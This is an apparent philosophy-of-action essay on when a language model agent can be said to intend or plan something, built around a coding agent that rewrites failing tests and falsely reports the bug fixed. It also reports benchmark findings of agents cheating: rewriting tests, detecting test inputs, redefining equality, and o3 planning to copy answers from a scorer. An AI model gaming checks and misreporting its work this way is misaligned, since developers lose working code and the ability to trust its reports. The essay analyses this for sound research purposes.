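# When it is accurate to say that a language model agent intends or plans something

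## What is claimed when a language model agent is said to intend something

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that the text it produces leads to actions such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. People who report on these agents often describe them in terms of human purpose, saying that an agent "tried to" hide an error, "planned to" get round a restriction or "meant to" mislead its user. On the account most philosophers of action now accept, an intention is a state that is directed at an outcome or action, settles what the agent will do, and guides how it does it. Whether a given agent had such a state depends partly on what "intention" means and partly on the facts about that agent.

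### A coding agent that edits the tests

Suppose a company's delivery program prints wrong dates around the end of February. The program has twelve automated tests that compare its output with the correct answers, and three of them fail. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the program. The agent changes the code twice without success. It then replaces the correct dates in the three failing tests with the wrong dates that the program prints. All twelve tests now pass, and the agent reports that the bug is fixed.

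The agent may have mistakenly thought the expected dates were wrong and "corrected" them. It may have acted from a habit, learned in training, of editing failing tests whenever it can edit the file, whatever the edit achieves. Or it may have edited the tests with the intention of making the work look finished. All three explanations fit what happened, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do on the next task.

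| The next task | After a mistake | From habit | With the intention to make the work look finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions state that the tests are correct | Repairs the program | Edits the tests | Edits the tests if the edit is likely to go unnoticed |
| The test file is locked | Works on the program | Tries the edit, fails, has no substitute ready | Looks for another route to a pass, such as code that recognises the test inputs |
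| The developer will read every change to the tests | Edits openly if the tests still seem wrong | Edits the tests | Repairs the program, or disguises the change |

The habit column assumes that the agent has a single habit, but training can produce several. An agent with one habit of editing tests and another of writing code to get around locked tests would behave much like the agent with the intention, until it faced a situation that neither habit covered.

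Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar distinction in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, or it may whine to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining anyway, that is some evidence that it has learned only that whining gets the door opened.

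Real agents do edit tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. It instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, built from real multi-file software projects. Some models mostly rewrote the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) observed similar explicit cheating in two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Such behaviour is rarer outside the laboratory. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found severe cases of agents weakening checks or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection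 of real coding work.

Rates like these don't show whether an agent acted from habit or intention. They don't always rule out mistakes either, though mistakes are easier to rule out. Under Transluce's scoring rules, an agent avoids the "severe" label if it was wrong about something it had some basis to believe, such as a test log it misread, but not if it reported a result that has no source in the record. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes how OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to copy the answer out of the scoring system. When METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. That makes a misunderstanding unlikely, but it doesn't rule out habit, since people who bite their nails generally know they are doing it and would rather not.

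### How the agent works

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a language model gives the token "be" a high probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the tokens in an enormous body of text and code. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the resulting model as one that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and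 on answers that people have ranked.

Much of the later training works by reward. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If it counts passing tests, an unnoticed edit to the tests is reinforced as much as a real repair. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains the spread of such cheating this way. METR points out that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. So saying that an agent under evaluation "edited the tests to get the reward" can at most describe what the agent was trying to get, not what it gained from the edit.

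Saying that a language model "only predicts words" does not show that it cannot intend anything. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and it leaves out later training, which has other objectives.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that controls how the model is called. In the delivery example, the harness puts together a text containing the standing instructions, the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model continues the text with some reasoning and a command, such as one to run the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model writes its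 final report. The weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so only the text and any notes in files carry over from one step to the next. A plan that lasts an hour must therefore be written down or be recoverable from the text.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. It lets the model work through problems that need more steps than a single pass through the network allows. It may not be a reliable record of deliberation, although it looks like one. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

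Calling a language model an "agent" does not settle whether it intends anything. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) points out that computer scientists use the word for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, while philosophers reserve it for things that have some control over what they do.

### Looking inside the network

While a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or the fact that a noun is plural.

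The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". To find out whether the network registers that the subject is plural, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations and learns to sort sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. It also isn't always clear what a probe has learned. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance when the same statements were negated, apparently because they had learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the training examples.

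To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, such as the one that separates plural from singular. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses this method to inject the pattern for a known concept and measures how the model's reports about its own state change. Patching means copying activations from one run into another. For example, researchers can copy activations from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether the next word changes from "are" to "is". If it does, the copied activations carried information that the choice of verb depended on.

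In the delivery example, too, a probe might detect the concept of deception while the agent edits the tests, but the concept could be active merely because the instructions warn against cheating. Researchers would begin to have evidence that the concept helped produce the edit only if removing the concept changed the edit.

### What an intention is not

A goal, in the weak sense that suits machines, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system has committed itself to it. In this sense, the agent that edits tests from habit has the goal of passing tests. Even this kind of goal is hard to establish. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. It studies an agent that navigates a grid, combining measurements of the agent's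 moves with an analysis of its internal representations.

Desire is closer to intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers largely agree that whoever intends something also wants it, in a thin sense of wanting whose basic sign is trying to get the thing. But a person can want something without intending it. Someone may want both to go out and to stay in, and has an intention only once the matter is settled. Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this commitment. Patrick Butlin, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, has stricter requirements for desire. He holds that a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language model agents do not meet these requirements, because their designers specify their goals. But if intending requires only the thin kind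 of wanting, an agent could lack desires in Butlin's sense and still intend to finish a task.

An intention also differs from a prediction, although "I'm going to repair the date function" could express either. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, holds that the two are justified differently, a prediction by evidence and an intention by reasons for acting. Her example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list and the shopper corrects the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*. The example is apt for language models because they are first trained to predict text. If an agent writes "I will repair the date function" and then finds that it has changed something else, it makes the shopper's correction if it goes back and repairs the function rather than revising its account of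 what it was doing.

Side effects are the hardest cases in practice. Anscombe imagines a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping, and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as poisoning the household intentionally although he does not intend to. Anscombe defines intentional action by a range of answers and puts his answer outside it, but she then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. There is much more dispute about the adverb "intentionally" than about whether a result can be foreseen without being the purpose of the action.

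The developer's false belief that the bug is gone could be a side effect of the agent editing the tests to make them pass, rather than something it intended. Anscombe offers a way to separate the cases: a person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the other won't happen. The agent could be told that the developer checks every changed test by hand, so an edit will mislead nobody. It would then lose its reason for editing the tests if it was trying to mislead the developer, but not if it was trying to make the twelve tests pass.

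Finally, philosophers also use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which is different from intending to do something. A sentence about Paris has this property, and perhaps a feature that represents the test file does too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that the words of language models have intentionality because the models produce them by using a mapping between their internal states and the world. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't settle whether a model does the mapping, or anything else, intentionally.

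### Three uses of the word

Anscombe opens her book with three ways of speaking about intention. A person can intend to do something later, act with a further intention, or do something intentionally. She thought it implausible that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous between them. The now orthodox view explains acting intentionally and acting with an intention in terms of intention as a mental state. Some of her followers resist this view and treat intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it.

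For someone reading a report about an agent, the three uses come with different burdens of proof:

- "The agent planned to edit the tests" places an intention before the action. It needs evidence from that earlier time, in the agent's notes or its activations, and the edit alone does not supply it.
- "The agent edited the tests to make the work look finished" names what the edit was for. The evidence has to show that the edit depended on that outcome.
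- "The agent edited the tests intentionally" may claim much less: that the edit was no accident, as it would have been if a search-and-replace meant for the program had also altered the test file. A person can wave an arm intentionally without having planned it, so a deliberate edit does not imply an earlier plan.

Reports slide easily from the last of these to the first.

### The order in which to judge a claim

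A standard for intention has to be chosen before anyone can judge whether an agent meets it. Bratman's theory requires commitments that persist and rule out rival options. The intentional stance requires much less, since it attributes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. Millière and Buckner trace many disputes about language models to background assumptions like these, which are often unstated and determine what counts as evidence.

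A claim about intention also has a holder, the thing said to have the intention. In "the model intended it", "the model" could mean the trained network, the character the network plays in a conversation, or the running agent with its harness, files and notes. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

Evidence that an agent intends something can come from what it does when the situation changes, what it wrote before and after acting, and what its activations contained and caused. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside a network are too fragile to establish beliefs, desires or intentions without a grounding in behaviour. Behaviour alone can also be inconclusive, because a habit and an intention can produce the same edit.

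The last step is to weigh the evidence, and the conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. In the delivery example, the conclusion might be that the running agent intended, by Bratman's standard, for the tests to pass, and that nothing so far shows it intended to mislead the developer.

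## Intention as commitment to a plan

Some philosophers hold that an intention is a definite feature of an agent, not just a convenient way of describing the agent. They disagree about whether that feature is an order among the agent's reasons, a particular kind of cause, or a commitment to a plan. A language model agent could meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

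Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). In this sense of the question, a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

A person can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or by explaining that the movement was a spasm that happened as they were falling asleep. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" does answer a "Why?" question, but it gives a cause rather than a reason. Someone who says "for no particular reason" has accepted the question, and the action still counts as intentional.

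One action usually has several true descriptions, and a person may accept the question under one and reject it under another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who throws a baseball intentionally and breaks a window with it unintentionally. Repeating the question puts the accepted descriptions in order. If the man at Anscombe's pump is trying to murder the household, he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the water supply, and fills it to poison the people who drink from it. Each description gives the intention behind the previous one. In the coding agent's case, the series might be that it writes new dates into the test file to make three tests pass, and makes them pass so that the work looks finished. The evidence could support the first step but not the second.

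Anscombe does not think the series records an inner process. She argues that calling an action intentional does not attribute an extra feature to it, and that it is a mistake to locate the "real" intention in an act of will that starts the movement. Her view therefore fits poorly with accounts that treat intention as a state of the agent. If she is right, no probe could isolate an intention, because the intention lies in how the agent's actions and reasons are connected.

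She also requires what she calls practical knowledge, which lets people say what they are doing without looking. Similarly, someone directing a building project from a distance can say what the builders are doing because they gave the orders. A coding agent that reads its own log to find out that it changed the tests is like the detective who follows the shopper. Its answer would express practical knowledge only if it came from whatever produced the edit.

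Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, objects that this asks too much. Someone pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten legible copies may not know whether it is working, but if the tenth copy comes out legible, he made it intentionally. The example is compatible with a weaker requirement, which Clark illustrates in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* with a case from Kieran Setiya. A husband's humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy, but if he has no idea that it is, he isn't driving her crazy intentionally.

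Awareness isn't sufficient, though. Clark discusses the philosopher Sarah Paul's example of Anna, who decides to end a love affair and believes that she will, but is so attached that she will never even try. Clark concludes that Anna believes she will end the affair but doesn't intend to. An agent may be in the same position when it writes "I will repair the date function" but every step it then takes leads to the test file.

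### Davidson and the right kind of cause

In the early 1960s, many philosophers held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. For example, saying that a driver was signalling explains why he raised his arm. Davidson replied in a 1963 essay that the driver could have a reason to signal and still raise his arm for a different reason. He argued that the reason the driver acted on is the one that caused the action.

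For Davidson, the cause of an action is a pair of attitudes, which he calls the primary reason. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, which can be anything from a passing urge to a moral principle. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. Like Anscombe, Davidson holds that a reason explains an action only under a particular description. In his example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. His wanting light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although he did both with one movement of the hand.

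Davidson showed in 1973 that a suitable belief and desire can cause someone to do something without his doing it intentionally. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They caused him to let go, and would have given him a reason to, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

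Davidson compares this with a case of Daniel Bennett's in which a gunman's bullet goes nowhere near the man he wants to kill, but the shot frightens some wild pigs, and they run the man down and kill him. In that case, the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out. This might solve the pigs case but not the climber's, where the chain goes wrong inside the agent. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. His account therefore ends with a formula he called incomplete, that someone acts with an intention when attitudes that justify the action cause it "in the right way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this gap can't be closed, while others try to close it with forms of guidance that also occur outside intentional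 action.

A case like the climber's can also arise with a language model. Suppose the coding agent's written reasoning warns several times against replacing the expected dates with the program's output. Models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, so the repeated wording might make that edit more likely. The thought of the edit would then have caused the edit, without anything having selected it as a means to an end. A patching experiment that traces the edit to some internal state can therefore identify a cause without showing whether it is the right kind of cause.

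Davidson changed his mind about what an intention is. In 1963 he thought that when James goes to church to please his mother, the phrase "the intention of pleasing his mother" only redescribes his action and does not refer to a state. By 1978 he had noticed that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything to build it, so intending must be a state that can exist without action. The same state is present during action. A person writing the "a" of "action" already intends to write the "c", and starting the word need not have changed that attitude.

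### Bratman's planning theory

Davidson described the state of intending as an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, gave a different account. He started from intentions about future actions and asked what role they play between deciding and acting.

Bratman's case against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires rests on commitment. A person may still be deliberating about whether to act on even her strongest desire, but once she intends to do something, she is disposed not to reconsider. It is also irrational to intend two things while knowing that they exclude each other, but not to want both. Intentions can't be reduced to judgements about what is best either, since people can choose between two options while knowing that neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds his reason for not treating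 an intention as one more consideration in favour of acting. If it were, merely deciding to do something foolish could give a person enough reason to do it.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. Their examples involve a woman who plans to give a lecture until noon, buy a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school.

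Her plan is partial because it leaves some hours empty and fixes ends while leaving means open. For example, she has decided to buy the book but not which route to take or which card to pay with. The plan is therefore hierarchical, and she fills in larger intentions with smaller ones as the time for them comes. The plan must also be fairly stable, because it would save her no thinking if she reconsidered it at every turn.

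Two demands apply to such plans. The first is consistency, both within the plan and with the agent's beliefs, so that the whole plan could succeed if those beliefs are true. If someone plans to pay cash for a book, planning to spend all her cash at lunch is inconsistent with that. If she plans only to buy the book, the two plans are consistent, because she could pay by card. The second demand is means-end coherence. She need not know yet how she will get the book, but she must work it out before it is too late.

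From these demands come the roles that an intention plays. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman writes that prior plans pose problems of means, filter the solutions, and guide action:

- Having decided to read a certain book today, the woman faces the question of how to get it, and can think about the library and the bookshop instead of everything else she might do with the day.
- She leaves out of consideration whatever would stop her from getting to the meeting on time.
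- While she acts, she keeps track of whether it is working. If the bookshop is shut, she tries the library.

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a "compatibility filter" checks each new option against the agent's existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the options that pass. A second mechanism can override the filter when something important turns up. If this mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans are useless, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should have stopped. Even after an override, the agent may deliberate and decide to keep its old plan.

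They also distinguish a plan an agent has adopted from one it only knows about, which is more like a recipe. A language model trained on a large amount of code has presumably learned many recipes for getting around a failing test. Finding such a recipe in the model's weights, or getting the model to recite one, does not show that an agent running on that model has adopted it.

### What the agent intends and what it only foresees

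Bratman uses two imaginary bombers to distinguish an intended means from an expected side effect (the passage is reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*). Both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door. He has worried a lot about the children and concluded that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs their deaths. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend it. Some philosophers base a moral principle on this difference, but Bratman is interested in the psychology.

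The two bombers' psychology differs in the roles their intentions play. If the children leave for another town the day before the raid, Terror Bomber has a problem to solve, while Strategic Bomber is relieved and flies the same mission. If a colleague proposes a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, the proposal conflicts only with Terror Bomber's plan. And if the bombs miss the school, only Terror Bomber has a reason to turn back.

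The developer's false belief that the delivery program works can be intended or merely foreseen in the same way. If the coding agent intends that belief, it has to plan for the developer opening the test file. It will avoid writing "changed expected dates to match output" in the note with the edit, and it will look for another explanation that would preserve the belief if the developer asks about February. If the belief is only a side effect of getting the tests to pass, the agent's plan gives it no reason to leave out that note. Finding the note in the record would therefore be good evidence against the claim that the agent intended to mislead.

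It isn't always clear what belongs to the plan. Jonathan Bennett argued that even Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, so strictly he need not intend their deaths. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* discusses the general difficulty, known as the closeness problem, that some parts of an action are too closely connected to sort into intended and foreseen. Someone defending the coding agent could say that it intended the tests to pass but did not intend them to stop detecting the bug. That defence is weak, because each edited test passes precisely by accepting the wrong date. The developer's belief is less closely connected to the tests passing, since they would pass even if the developer knew everything.

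### Why harmful side effects seem intentional

People who judge such cases consider more than the agent's plan. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

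Most people who read about harm (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about help (77%) said that he did not help it intentionally. His attitude to the environment is the same in both stories.

A second experiment, with 42 people, set the story on a battlefield. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. When the order put the soldiers in danger, 77% of participants said he endangered them intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, 70% said he did not help them intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame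 may explain the difference.

The participants who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally were not obviously mistaken, since Bratman, for one, thinks that a side effect can sometimes be intentional. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the later research, sorts explanations of these judgments into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action itself and those that do not. Participants could judge the harm intentional without supposing that the chairman was aiming at it. But a reader of a report that says "the agent intentionally disabled the check" may infer that the AI agent was aiming to disable it.

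Incident reports are mostly about harm, so this bias will usually push judges toward attributing intention. A judge can allow for it by imagining a good outcome in place of the bad one, with the rest of the evidence unchanged. Suppose the coding agent's edit had also made the test file run faster. Few people would say that the agent intended to speed up the tests merely because it could have foreseen that result. If the only evidence that it intended to mislead the developer is that it could have foreseen doing so, that evidence is just as weak.

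### The checklist applied to the coding agent

Each account can be turned into questions about the agent that replaced the correct dates.

| Account | Question about the agent | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anscombe | Does it have an answer to "Why did you change the tests?" that fits the rest of what it does? | Its stated reason, compared with its earlier and later steps |
| Anscombe | Does it know what it is doing without looking? | A correct description of the edit given before any log or output shows it |
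| Davidson | Did it favour some outcome and believe that the edit would bring it about? | Other choices that favour the same outcome; correct expectations about what the edit will do |
| Davidson | Did that attitude and belief cause the edit, in the right way? | The edit disappears when the belief changes, and does not appear when the text merely mentions it |
| Bratman | Has it settled on the outcome? | The aim lasts through interruptions and minor setbacks |
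| Bratman | Does the aim pose problems of means? | A search for another route when one is blocked |
| Bratman | Does the aim filter options? | It passes over steps that would defeat the aim |
| Bratman | Does the aim guide what it does? | It checks whether a step has worked and corrects it if not |

Bratman's standard gives some support to the claim that the agent intended the tests to pass, since the agent kept the same end through two failures and changed the means. But a habit of editing tests would look the same so far. By Davidson's standard, a suitable pair of attitudes is easy to construct, because the developer asked for a working program, passing tests are the usual sign of one, and the edit obviously makes the tests pass. But this shows only that the agent could have had such a reason, and we still need evidence that the reason produced the edit. By Anscombe's standard, the agent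 would have to be able to say that it was changing the tests to make them pass, and saying so would have to be more than a plausible guess from its own log.

The claim that the agent intended to mislead the developer has weaker support on every point. No step in the example was useful only for deception. The strongest evidence is the false report that the bug is fixed, but an agent that treats passing tests as a repair would write the same sentence. To support the claim, an investigator would need something like a discarded draft of the note that admitted the change, or a step whose only use was to keep the developer away from the test file.

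### Whether the standard is too human

One objection to applying Bratman's theory to language model agents is that it describes creatures like us. People make plans partly because they can't think everything through at the moment of acting. Bratman says in *Rational Planning Agency* that planning fits our resource limits. He also told Stanford News, in *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, that fitting plans together is part of what it means "for humans" to have unified thinking about what they are doing. An artificial agent with enough computing power might choose the best action afresh at each moment and have no use for stable plans. It seems odd to conclude from this that it never intends to do anything.

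Bratman and colleagues answered part of this objection in advance. They write that agents are resource-bounded, "whether humans or robots", because no agent can do unlimited computation in no time, and the world keeps changing while it thinks. They grant that calculating the best action at every instant may be a plausible model for an idealised agent without such limits, but today's language model agents do have them. A single pass through the network does a limited amount of work, the agent can take in only a finite amount of text, and someone else may change the files while it is working. Even an agent with a good memory can use plans to coordinate with others and carry out long projects whose parts must fit together.

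A model's limits differ from ours in that it can reread the whole record at each step, so reconsidering a decision may take it much less effort than it takes a person. An agent might therefore give up its plans more readily than people do. If it drops its aim whenever a new message arrives, it has had a series of brief aims rather than one hour-long intention. Dropping the aim only when it learns something relevant is compatible with Bratman's standard, under which an intention resists reconsideration but can still be revised.

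Philosophers also dispute whether the demands of consistency and coherence bind even people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny regard these demands as a myth and think there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. Bratman now defends the demands partly by connecting them to self-governance, which he values for its own sake. It is hard to say whether that defence applies to a coding agent. Someone using the checklist to judge the agent can leave the matter open, because they need to determine only whether some state of the agent plays the roles of an intention, not whether the agent would be irrational if no state did.

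The objection is partly right, because an agent that fails Bratman's test can still have acted for a reason. Bratman accepts that people sometimes act intentionally on the spur of the moment, without a plan. If the coding agent edited the tests in a single step and nothing it did before or after depended on an aim it had settled on, a report should not say that it planned the edit. The agent may still have made the edit to get the tests to pass, but that claim has to meet Davidson's standard instead.

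## Attributing intentions because they predict behaviour

A developer can often predict what a coding agent will do next without knowing anything about the network inside it, just by supposing that the agent wants the tests to pass and knows which files it can edit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of mind on the success of such predictions. His *True Believers* describes two pictures of belief. Having a particular belief may be an internal matter of fact, like having a particular virus, or it may be more like having style or talent. Dennett drew on both pictures, holding that there are facts about what people believe, but that these facts are patterns in behaviour, which an observer sees only by interpreting the person as a rational agent.

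### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett calls his three strategies for predicting a system "stances". Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains them and applies them to chatbots. They apply to the coding agent like this:

- The physical stance predicts from the laws of physics. An observer would have to follow the electrical state of the chips through billions of operations for every word. This works for anything in principle, but in practice only for fairly simple systems.
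- The design stance assumes that a system will do what its makers designed it to do. The agent's makers trained it to fix programs, so it will probably read the code, run the tests and change something. The design stance gives little idea of what it will change.
- The intentional stance gives the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, considering what it can perceive, what it needs and what has happened to it. It then predicts that the system will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. If the agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the test file is locked, it will look for another route.

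The observer has to assign beliefs and desires together. A thirsty animal that sees water will normally walk towards it, but not if it believes a predator is waiting there.

According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". But his rule of parsimony says that an observer should take the intentional stance only if it gives predictions that the other stances can't feasibly give, and should attribute nothing more specific than those predictions require. By this rule, an observer should say that the coding agent wants to mislead the developer only if that desire predicts behaviour that a desire for the tests to pass does not.

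### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six pictures to answer the objection that this theory makes beliefs and desires a useful fiction. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program drew all of them by printing five black bars and adding random error, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it takes far fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…". In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this method takes no fewer bits than sending every dot.

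Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense if a description of a system's behaviour that uses them is shorter than a record of its every movement.

A good description may still get some things wrong. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of errors. Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that one of them is wrong. This is a problem for anyone judging an incident report, because two different attributions of intention could both predict an agent's behaviour better than chance.

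Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. The observer could also predict the move almost at once, with some risk of error, by working out which move is best for White. Someone who thought only about the rule, which contains nothing about chess, would miss the pattern that makes the quick prediction possible.

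Dennett does not require anything inside the system to match the pattern. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears among structures in the brain. Dennett quotes Anscombe against him. She said that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of mental processes, and valued it for describing an order that is present whenever people act intentionally.

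### Thermostats and look-up tables

Thermostats seem to be a problem for this theory, since we can say that one closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder. Dennett accepts this description but thinks it attributes very little. As Frankish explains, the thermostat can't distinguish rooms and temperatures from other things, so at most it believes that something is too something. The description also has no advantage over "it closes the switch below 65 degrees", which is just as short and predicts just as well.

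Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a way to tell the trivial cases from the others. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By contrast, a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. By Bennett's test, saying that a coding agent wants tests to pass is more informative if it connects behaviour that otherwise has little in common, such as rewriting a test, detecting the test inputs and redefining "equals".

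The standard objection to Dennett comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its behaviour could be just like an intelligent person's, and the intentional stance would predict it equally well. But Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations did all the thinking. If he is right, a system doesn't necessarily have a mind just because attributing intentions to it predicts its behaviour.

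Dennett replies that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose a conversation has fifty turns and each turn could sensibly go a hundred ways. The table would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that converses well must therefore produce its replies in a way that needs less storage. Block may still be right about the imaginary machine, but it gives little reason to distrust the intentional stance towards real ones.

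A language model is far too small to contain Block's table, but it could contain many small tables. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers left all games with one of the four possible openings out of the training data. The model did just as well in those games, so it had not simply memorised the games it was trained on. However, the coding agent's habit of editing failing tests would amount to a table with a single entry, and the Othello result does not rule that out.

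### Whether language models have stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking for internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of the representations, but that isn't enough for a theory like Dennett's. On such a theory, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. A model whose behaviour is too disorganised to promote any goal would therefore have no desires on this theory, however well it represents the world.

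Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. This is their reply to the objection that a language model can hardly act because it only produces text. They also point to experiments by Mei and colleagues in which chatbots played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT versions made more generous offers as proposer. The newer version didn't change its offers, but after playing the proposer it asked for less as responder.

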